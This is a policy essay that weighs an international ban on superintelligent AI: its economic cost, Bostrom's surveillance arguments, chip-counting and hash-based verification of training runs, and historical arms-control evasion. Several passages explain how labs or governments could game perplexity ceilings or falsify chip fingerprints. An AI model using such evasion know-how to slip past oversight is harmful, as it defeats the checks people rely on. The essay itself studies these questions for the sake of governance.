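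The ceilings need a measure of ability, and Altman and Brockman suggested one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is called perplexity and measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it has never seen and assigns a probability to each next word or part of a word. If the model gives the correct one a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A lower number means better prediction. More exactly, for N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

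perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is more practical than most tests of ability because developers can often forecast it from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A regulator could therefore estimate before a training run whether the model would exceed the ceiling. But there is no natural perplexity threshold for superhuman AI. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small language models predicted text better than people did, though the models were far less capable than people at most other things.

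Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on perplexity and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which need not improve a model's ability to predict text. A company that had reached the ceiling could keep making its agents better at hacking or AI research without changing their perplexity much.

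Kaplan's criticism is serious because agents able to do AI research could start an intelligence explosion. Companies could combine perplexity with limits on total training compute, including reinforcement learning, and with direct tests of dangerous abilities. A laboratory would then have to game several measures at once. The combination would still depend on honest reporting unless outsiders could examine the models.

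Governments have also begun to propose international rules. On the same day as Altman and Brockman, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

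The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Burnham has chosen a forum with the right members. But the proposal announced in November sets no limit on capability, and a shared principle does not change what a country gains by racing. The promised disclosures and independent checks could be more useful, because governments could use them to learn how to verify a stricter agreement. Scher and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, starting with transparency and building up to their full treaty.

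### What a ban would cost

A ban would give up whatever people could gain from AI beyond the limit. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise annual world output by 7 per cent, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. Much of that gain could come from wider use of the kind of AI that already exists, which the MIRI draft would let people keep using. The Act could prevent more of that gain if its precursor traits make the leading existing models illegal.

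Larger estimates concern AI that nobody has built yet. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. If he is right, a ten-year halt might delay cures that scientists would need most of a century to find without such AI. The MIRI draft encourages specialised AI for drug discovery, which would recover part of the loss. But Amodei's forecast depends on general systems that can plan and run research themselves, which a ban is meant to prevent. Amodei has since called for a slowdown.

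Bostrom gives the strongest argument against a long halt in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive now will eventually die without a medical revolution. Suppose superintelligence could end ageing and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A person with 40 years left could then expect to live longer if the chance of catastrophe was below 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. If later generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss and the acceptable risk falls sharply.

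Even for people alive today, this calculation compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, whereas a temporary ban only postpones it. About 60 million people die each year, and a generous assumption is that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. McAleese guessed that each further year of safety research would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. With some eight billion people alive, one point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. On these figures, a year's delay would prevent slightly more deaths than it would allow, but it would not be worthwhile if research reduced the risk by less than about three quarters of a point a year.

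Bostrom concludes that developers should often move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This would concentrate safety research in the period when scientists have the most relevant systems to study. But developers would also have to stop just when each competitor has the most to gain by continuing, and when AI may already be speeding up its own development.

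## Whether a ban needs a totalitarian state

Kurzweil's most serious objection to broad bans is that enforcing them would require a totalitarian state. In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "Totalitarian Relinquishment", he writes that only "a worldwide totalitarian system that relinquishes the very idea of progress" could stop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics from advancing. He thinks such a system is unlikely because cheap communication spreads power. He points to the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, whose opponents used fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers to get round official control of information.

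The philosopher Max More had made the point more sharply soon after Joy's essay came out, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy, because six billion people would never all agree to it, and wrote that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He reminded Joy that past rulers who wanted to limit knowledge had burned books and put science under state control. George Gilder and Richard Vigilante, writing in *The American Spectator* in 2001, feared that Joy had given governments a new reason to take charge of science and technology.

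Kurzweil's version is easy to accept if a ban covers nearly all technology, since a state that forbade progress in general would have to control most of what people do. A ban on superintelligence leaves most technology alone, so the objection needs a longer argument to reach it. It seems to require four premises:

1. Many people could do the forbidden thing.
2. If even one of them succeeds, the ban has failed.
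3. The only way to stop all of them is to watch everyone.
4. A state that watches everyone is totalitarian.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best defence of the first three premises is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses them to make a case for surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball through luck, not care, and that they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

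Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion with two sheets of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government that learned this first might close every university physics department, but it could not say why. Physicists would wonder what the secret was, some would work it out, and one would eventually reveal it. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing either. He calls this the optimistic version, and in the pessimistic one order breaks down completely.

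Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make it extremely likely that civilisation is devastated, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

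He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the damage happens | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An experiment unexpectedly turns the planet into exotic matter | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people decide to go ahead | More caution before the first use |
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that stops people before they act |
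| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something disastrous | Global governance |
| 2b | A much worse form of global warming | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global governance, plus policing if the acts are hard to see |

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much to reduce the "easy nukes" type of vulnerability. He guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass devastation, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands, and halving their number helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. Governments would therefore have to be able to intercept nearly every attempt.

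To show what this could involve, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, whose cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI programs classify what each wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send police or a drone.

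He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, which was below 1 per cent of world output only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He also assumes the $140 figure rather than estimating it from the price of equipment.

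False alarms might be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting, which makes about 8,000 plotters today, and that the AI wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each day. Officers would then have to check about eight million false alarms a day, a thousand for every plotter. At five minutes each, this would take more than 80,000 officers working eight-hour days, seven days a week. A rich world could pay them, but every day they would look into the private lives of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Kelsey Piper wrote in *Vox* that universal surveillance would also do nothing to stop a government from enforcing the law selectively or making legitimate conduct a crime.

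Readers often take Bostrom to be recommending the panopticon. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated his plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote. After a reader objected, the essay's writer admitted to having been "a little sloppy". Bostrom says the chance of a black ball is one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, but he offers "no judgment" on whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He thinks halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though he supports giving up especially dangerous lines of research.

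His practical suggestions are much milder than the panopticon. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, track important materials and equipment, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

Bostrom argues for having a surveillance system ready before anyone knows that it will be necessary. A blogger might explain how to turn a published result into a weapon, and a government could not build reliable surveillance in the few days it had left. It could instead build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could turn on. He also writes that, for this argument, it would be enough for a single superpower to become dominant and impose safety on everyone else.

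### How many people could break the rule

Bostrom's four types help to test the first premise, because he applies them to AI himself. In a note, he classes a race to build superintelligence as type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a more reckless rival overtake it. The danger then comes from a few powerful organisations, and the remedy is an agreement among them. Watching the general public would not help, since the public cannot build such a system.

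How many people could break a ban also decides how good enforcement has to be. If N people or groups could do the forbidden thing, a share w of them try, and enforcers stop a share c of the attempts, the expected number of successes is

N × w × (1 − c)

The table shows what share of attempts enforcers would have to stop to keep the chance that any succeeds below 10 per cent, if the attempts are independent.

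| Who could do it | Share who would try | Expected attempts | Share that enforcers must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 companies and governments | 1 in 20 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 million people | 1 in a million | 10 | 99% |
| A billion people | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 99.99% |

Arms inspectors could plausibly stop nine in ten attempts by large organisations. But a ban that had to stop 9,999 in 10,000 attempts might well require something like the panopticon, because no police force comes close to that rate for serious crimes.

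The second premise, that one success is enough, depends on what the person succeeds in doing. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorists would then become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. People who want to ban superintelligence think it resembles the pathogen. Critics who think this view exaggerates the danger cannot rely on the second premise, because if one illegal superintelligence would not be a disaster, a ban could miss a few violators without failing.

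### When inspectors can watch chips

The third premise, that stopping everyone requires watching everyone, is false for any activity that needs something rare and conspicuous. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium without following every physicist. For AI, what is rare and conspicuous is a large number of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues consider their treaty practical to verify because these chips are expensive and the most advanced AI needs thousands of them.

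Suppose the smallest dangerous training run takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. An Nvidia H100 chip, which performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years. To finish in one year, a developer would need some 8,000 chips working together. At 2025 prices these cost about $250 million, and with cooling they would use as much electricity as several thousand homes. An inspector can find a data centre of that size without entering anyone's house.

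But better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, the same training run takes about 33 chip-years after five years, so 33 chips in a rack or two could finish it in a year. After eight years it takes about 1.2 chip-years, so a person with one good chip could do in little more than a year what used to take a data centre. In Bostrom's terms, the danger would have changed from type 2a to type 1, and the third premise would be true.

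How soon that could happen depends mainly on how fast the training compute requirement falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Software progress is hard to measure because models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models from different years can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

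*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates of how fast the requirement falls. Epoch AI found that it halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that it falls about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated about threefold.

The price of using a model falls faster than this, and people often confuse the two rates. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year for the best models. Part of that fall came from competition between sellers and part from cheaper hardware. To remove those effects, they looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a threefold fall a year. This figure is still based on what customers pay to run models,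 so it is indirect evidence about training. Lower prices let more people run a finished model but do not reduce the number of chips needed to build a new one.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach that level fell. The weighted average is about sixtyfold a year, or a halving every two months. This is closer to what an enforcer needs to know, because someone who breaks a ban only has to reach a level that others have already reached, and can copy from them.

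Sixtyfold is probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, both of which make later models look more capable than they are. The commenter also thought threefold was too low for catching up, because studies of initial training leave out both later training stages and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers.

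The 2026 measurements also suggest a rate above threefold a year. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, a rate that was threefold a year is now between ninefold (3²) and 27-fold (3³). About tenfold is a reasonable central guess for late 2026, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. The table starts from 8,000 chip-years and also shows when 16 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave uninspected, could complete the work in a year.

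| Yearly fall in the requirement | Chip-years after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | 16 chips are enough after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2,600 | 880 | 290 | 5.6 years |
| 10 times | 790 | 79 | 8 | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 130 | 2.2 | 0.04 | 1.5 years |

The same chip is about two and a half times as fast in the low-precision format that Scher and colleagues assume, so each date in the last column would be less than a year earlier.

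None of these rates can continue for long. After five years at sixtyfold a year, one chip could do the whole training run in about five minutes, which is hard to believe. Many improvements also work best in very large training runs, and progress at small scales has been much slower than the usual figures suggest. That helps inspectors, because anyone hiding from them has to work at a small scale. Still, nobody knows where the improvements will stop. Inspecting data centres would be enough to enforce a ban in 2026, but on the central guess it would stop being enough before 2030 if research continued as before.

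### When research has to stop as well

A government could lower the legal limit each year as training comes to need less computing power. But the limit would soon reach the size of training runs that universities and small companies do for harmless reasons, and after that the power of an ordinary computer. The alternative is to slow the research that makes training more efficient, as the MIRI draft would do. This part of a ban comes closest to the state control of science that More feared, because it restricts what people may study and publish rather than the buildings that house chips.

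Research limits don't have to be perfect, however, because one illegal paper usually reduces the compute needed for training only a little, whereas one illegal training run might produce a superintelligence. If a research ban reduced the yearly improvement from tenfold to 1.5-fold, it would take about 15 years for 16 chips to become enough for such a run, and at 1.2-fold it would take 34. A government could miss a good deal of forbidden research and still gain decades, so the second premise mostly fails here and enforcers would not have to watch every mathematician. A sudden hundredfold improvement, found in secret, would be an exception.

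Limiting chips would itself slow any research that depends on experiments, and would remove the larger source of past progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and Besiroglu found that over the previous decade, better algorithms had contributed less than growth in computing power.

Democracies have restricted research before without becoming totalitarian, though with mixed success. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it until the government declassifies it. Bostrom also describes how several American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s.

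AI resembles encryption more than bomb design. Companies want it, universities teach the mathematics behind it, and a result fits into a few pages of code. A legal ban would therefore probably have to focus on the few thousand people who do the most advanced work, most of whom need an employer with many chips. Unlike rules that covered every student with a laptop, rules for these people could be strict without being unusual. About four million Americans are eligible to see classified information and accept background checks and limits on what they publish.

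### Inspections that democracies already accept

Free countries already watch some places very closely, which counts against the fourth premise's treatment of watching people as the mark of a totalitarian state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at every commercial nuclear power plant, and an American meat plant cannot slaughter animals for sale unless a government inspector is there. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have to assess the staff who handle them, and federal agencies vet them too.

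Democracies also let international inspectors into private businesses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit chemical plants in the United States, Germany, Japan and other countries to check that nobody is making weapons there. The company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection to protect trade secrets. If an American owner refuses to admit the inspectors, the government has to ask a judge for a warrant.

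Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors watched the gates and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a forbidden missile, but they had no right to move freely around the factory.

These inspections are intrusive, but they apply only to dangerous premises and to people who have chosen to work there. Checks on large data centres would be limited in the same way. The comparison fails once dangerous training can be done on a home computer, because no democracy has accepted routine inspections of homes.

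### Verification that reveals little

Even a data centre has secrets that its owner should be able to keep, such as customers' messages and the weights of commercial models. Inspectors need to know only whether the chips are doing something forbidden. Arms controllers have spent decades looking for ways to answer questions like this without revealing anything else.

The simplest is a device that shows only a result. In the late 1990s American, Russian and international experts worked on an instrument that would measure the plutonium inside a sealed container. Its computer would withhold the detailed readings and switch on a green light if the container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, or a red one if it did not.

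In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a more ambitious method, which lets an inspector confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and makes a pattern on a set of detectors. Before the test, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the exact opposite of the pattern a genuine warhead would make. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns cancel and the inspector sees a blank, while a fake leaves a visible difference. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use with which warhead, so the owner can't prepare a special set for the fake. Researchers later tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

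In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for inspecting AI training that uses digital fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a large file. Changing the file changes the number, but nobody can recover the file from the number. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of every declared training run. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from some chips, and the developer would have to show which run had produced them. To check the answer, the inspectors could have a short part of that run repeated on a computer both sides trusted. If the computer reported only whether the fingerprints matched, the inspectors would never see the model or its data.

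Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. If a hidden training run uses a share f of the chips at a site, and inspectors pick s chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of those involved is about

1 − (1 − f)^s

If a run uses 1 per cent of a site's chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip used in the run, whether the site has 50,000 chips or a million.

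Nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a government determined to cheat, for example by altering the chips to record false fingerprints. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips. They want the treaty's members to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, so that inspections could be less frequent and owners could use more of their hardware for safe purposes.

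A mechanism that can switch chips off is more dangerous than one that only reports on them, because a government could use it to deny computing power to its opponents. This is a small version of Bostrom's turnkey problem. He suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a system will operate, and each official sees only the information the task requires. If the United States and China each held one of two keys to a shutdown mechanism, neither could use it alone against critics at home, though they could still use it together against a third country.

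Methods of this kind work on hardware. They cannot prove that a researcher has not had a forbidden idea, so the limits on research would still depend on interviews, audits and informants.

### A lasting tyranny as a catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a different objection, which applies even if enforcing a ban doesn't require watching everyone. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he treats a world tyranny lasting centuries as a global catastrophe comparable to those that bans are supposed to prevent. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he begins by noting that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao.

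Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or a lucky accident, and answers that totalitarian states have trouble with succession. When a dictator dies, the next leaders have to carry on the system. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could close off that influence without falling behind. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and that the main technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem.

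Bryan Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. He says this is a guess, and it works out at about half a per cent per century. In the book chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), he warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for creating such a government.

Others agree about the danger but disagree on how likely it is. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who dislike a national government can leave, while nobody could leave a world government. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem below its highest priorities because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps. It would have to dominate a large part of the world and then make its rule secure.

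A treaty against superintelligence would fall short of Caplan's world government. The United States and China would remain separate countries with different political systems, each trying to catch the other cheating. Their citizens could still compare the two systems, and Caplan thinks such comparisons weaken tyrannies. The only freedom the treaty would remove everywhere is the freedom to build very powerful AI. But its members would also put pressure on countries that refused to join, perhaps for decades, and an institution with that much power could expand. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier.

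Caplan's own reasoning gives that claim some support. An AI system does not age, and its owner could design it to keep enforcing a dead ruler's policies. Officials who lose faith in a regime can refuse orders, but obedient AI police would keep carrying them out. Superintelligence could therefore solve the succession problem better than any earlier technology, and an unrestricted race to build it is one of the more plausible routes to a permanent tyranny.

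Suppose that a lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, and that a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 5. The ban would then be worth having unless it added more than five percentage points to the risk of tyranny. That increase would be as large as Caplan's estimate of the total risk of tyranny over the next thousand years, and the calculation leaves out any tyranny that the ban prevents. The result depends on taking the danger of AI seriously, which Caplan did not do in 2008. He wrote then that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and he compared the others, including AI, with the risk of dying in a plane crash. That comparison is much harder to defend now that AI systems can break into hardened company networks without help.

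### The surveillance in Kurzweil's programme

Opponents of broad bans cannot avoid surveillance either. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil wanted other protections besides fine-grained relinquishment, including oversight by regulators and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations". He pointed out that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out particular words from a large volume of telephone calls. He regarded balancing privacy and protection as a profound challenge, and cited the controversy over Carnivore, the FBI's system for reading email.

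Kurzweil's planetary immune system against dangerous replicators goes further. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he approvingly quotes Robert Freitas's description of "a comprehensive surveillance system" backed by factories that could quickly produce defenders. To catch the stealthy attack Kurzweil fears, the system would have to watch nearly everything, including people's bodies. In the same chapter, he warns that someone could put undetectable machines in food or water to monitor people and even control their thoughts. He does not explain how the public could be sure that the defensive machines were not doing the same.

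The narrow rule Kurzweil favours, against replicators that can survive in nature, would also be hard to enforce. Once many people own equipment that could build one, at least the first three premises apply to that rule, and perhaps all four. How much surveillance a ban needs depends far more on how many people could break it than on how much technology it covers. A ban on training runs that take 8,000 chips is broad in Kurzweil's sense, but inspectors could enforce it by visiting data centres. Enforcing a narrow ban on one design that anybody could make at home might require Bostrom's panopticon.

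Leaving AI unrestricted would also involve surveillance. Companies that sell very capable models to everyone have to search millions of conversations for the few in which someone is planning an attack, and the police have to find other ways to identify attackers who use downloaded models. After a disaster, the public might demand much more surveillance. Bostrom thinks that once a few great cities had been destroyed, people would support imprisoning a hundred innocent suspects for every real plotter. He adds that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it prevents a harsher one in a crisis. The same reasoning favours inspecting a few hundred data centres while the most dangerous AI still has to be built in a data centre.

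## Whether a ban drives research underground

Kurzweil's other main objection to broad bans is that responsible scientists would obey them, but the forbidden work would continue underground, "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". He argued that terrorists would end up with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

The objection that a ban drives research underground combines three claims: the work continues despite the ban, each hidden project is more dangerous than an open one would be, and defenders fall behind because they have given up knowledge they need. A ban can still be worth having when all three are partly true, depending on how much of the work survives and how much more dangerous it becomes.

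### When a leaky ban still helps

Suppose that 20 laboratories work openly on something dangerous, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The expected number of disasters is 0.2 a year. A ban closes 18 of the laboratories, and the other two go into hiding. Without inspectors or outside critics, each becomes three times as likely to cause a disaster, so the expected number is 0.06 a year. If defenders also fall so far behind that each disaster does twice as much harm, the expected harm equals that of 0.12 of the original disasters a year. The ban has still cut expected harm by 40 per cent, even with all the effects Kurzweil feared.

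In general, let s be the share of projects that continue, m the factor by which hiding raises each project's chance of disaster, and h the factor by which weaker defences raise the harm. A ban reduces the expected harm if

s × m × h < 1

In the example, m × h is 6, so the ban helps if fewer than one project in six survives. If five of the 20 laboratories went underground, the ban would do more harm than good.

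Kurzweil assumed that m is greater than 1, because nobody supervises hidden work. But people in hiding find it harder to buy equipment, hire experts and learn from colleagues, so a hidden project may achieve less than an open one. For a technology that is dangerous only when it works very well, m could be below 1.

### The treaty that Joy admired

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the United States, which gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for any other country to do the same. He explained that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards, so a country that develops them may be arming terrorists and hostile states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the decision into an international ban on developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons, but it lets countries continue research on vaccines and other protection.

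The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, which officially made civilian medicines and secretly worked on weapons. Estimates of the whole weapons programme's peak workforce run to about 60,000 people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the UN Security Council. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

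Kurzweil's first two claims fit this case well. The work continued, and secrecy made it more dangerous, because the story about meat hid from doctors how their patients had caught the disease. But the people who continued the work were employees of a superpower, not terrorists. The ban probably didn't create their programme, because the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Without the treaty, the United States might well have had a large programme too.

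The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Joy wrote that verification becomes harder the more closely forbidden work resembles legitimate work. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, so inspectors would have had a difficult job.

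### Nuclear safeguards and the Khan network

International inspectors have monitored nuclear programmes for much longer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. At first inspectors mostly visited sites where governments had declared material. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme in the 1980s, partly at a research centre that inspectors visited regularly, and the agency discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a voluntary additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and look for traces of nuclear material.

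Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, led the best-known attempt to evade these controls. From the late 1980s until 2003 his network sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using suppliers in Europe, Asia and Africa. His customers had all joined the treaty, though Pakistan never had. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In October 2003 Western governments, whose spies had been watching the network, stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

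The network lasted for well over a decade, and intelligence agencies and exiles did more to expose it than routine inspections did. Yet its customers got much less than they wanted. Libya never produced a useful amount of enriched uranium. Iran worked in secret for years and progressed far more slowly than a country able to buy the equipment openly would have.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged governments. How much good the treaty did depends on how many programmes it prevented. If it stopped only three, leaving nine out of twelve, a rise of one third in the danger from each of the nine would cancel the benefit. If it stopped 16 out of 25, the danger from each of the nine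 would have to nearly triple to cancel it.

### What small groups managed

Kurzweil was thinking mainly of terrorists, and Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what they could do. This Japanese religious group had about 10,000 members in Japan, a great deal of money and some trained scientists. Although Japanese law had banned biological weapons since 1982, the group tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to make and release them. As far as investigators know, it killed nobody that way.

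The group did make nerve gas, and its members used it to kill more than 20 people in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Months before the second attack, neighbours had complained of fumes from the group's compound, and police had found chemical residues nearby. Police were preparing a raid when the group attacked the subway, apparently to disrupt it. A hidden project that expects discovery may therefore act sooner, which is another way for m to exceed 1.

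Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that most terrorists lack, and it still achieved far less than the Soviet state. That is less reassuring today than it was in the 1990s, because an AI model might now supply some of the expertise the group was missing.

Bans on human reproductive cloning have held better. After scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the creation of cloned babies. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, said it had produced one, but it never offered proof. Nobody has confirmed a human clone since. The bans were easy to keep because cloning animals often failed and few people wanted a cloned child. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two live births.

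In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines forbade this. He had worked with a small team and recruited eight couples, one of whom dropped out. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and told nobody in authority. A journalist exposed the project after finding its entry in a public register of medical trials, and He published his own videos the same day. In 2019 a court found that he had forged ethical approval and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made such work a specific crime.

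He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment supports the claim that research done in secret is worse than research done openly. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was aiming for, and proper reviewers would probably have stopped him. But the work didn't stay hidden, because he wanted credit for it. A government that wanted a weapon would be harder to catch, since it would not be seeking fame.

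### Pauses in funding

Governments can also restrict research by refusing to pay for it. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or contagious. The pause stopped about 20 projects. Officials later exempted about half of them, including work on animal models for testing MERS treatments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each proposal.

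A presidential order in May 2025 began a second pause, which was to last until officials had written a new policy. It also ended American funding for such work in countries including China and Iran. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects.

Nobody has shown that either pause produced a secret laboratory. Scientists had little need for one, because work funded privately or by other governments remained legal. Researchers could also argue that a project fell outside the definition of the paused work. In 2016 officials decided that the first pause did not cover work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan that an American grant helped to fund, a decision critics still dispute. Restrictions like these can shift research to other places or funders without driving it underground.

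Kurzweil's third claim, that a ban deprives defenders of expertise, holds only if the ban covers the work they need. A pause that stopped scientists from testing MERS treatments would have set defenders back, and officials corrected this by exempting that work. The Biological Weapons Convention also permits protective research. The bans on whole fields that Kurzweil had in mind were more likely to cover work that defenders need.

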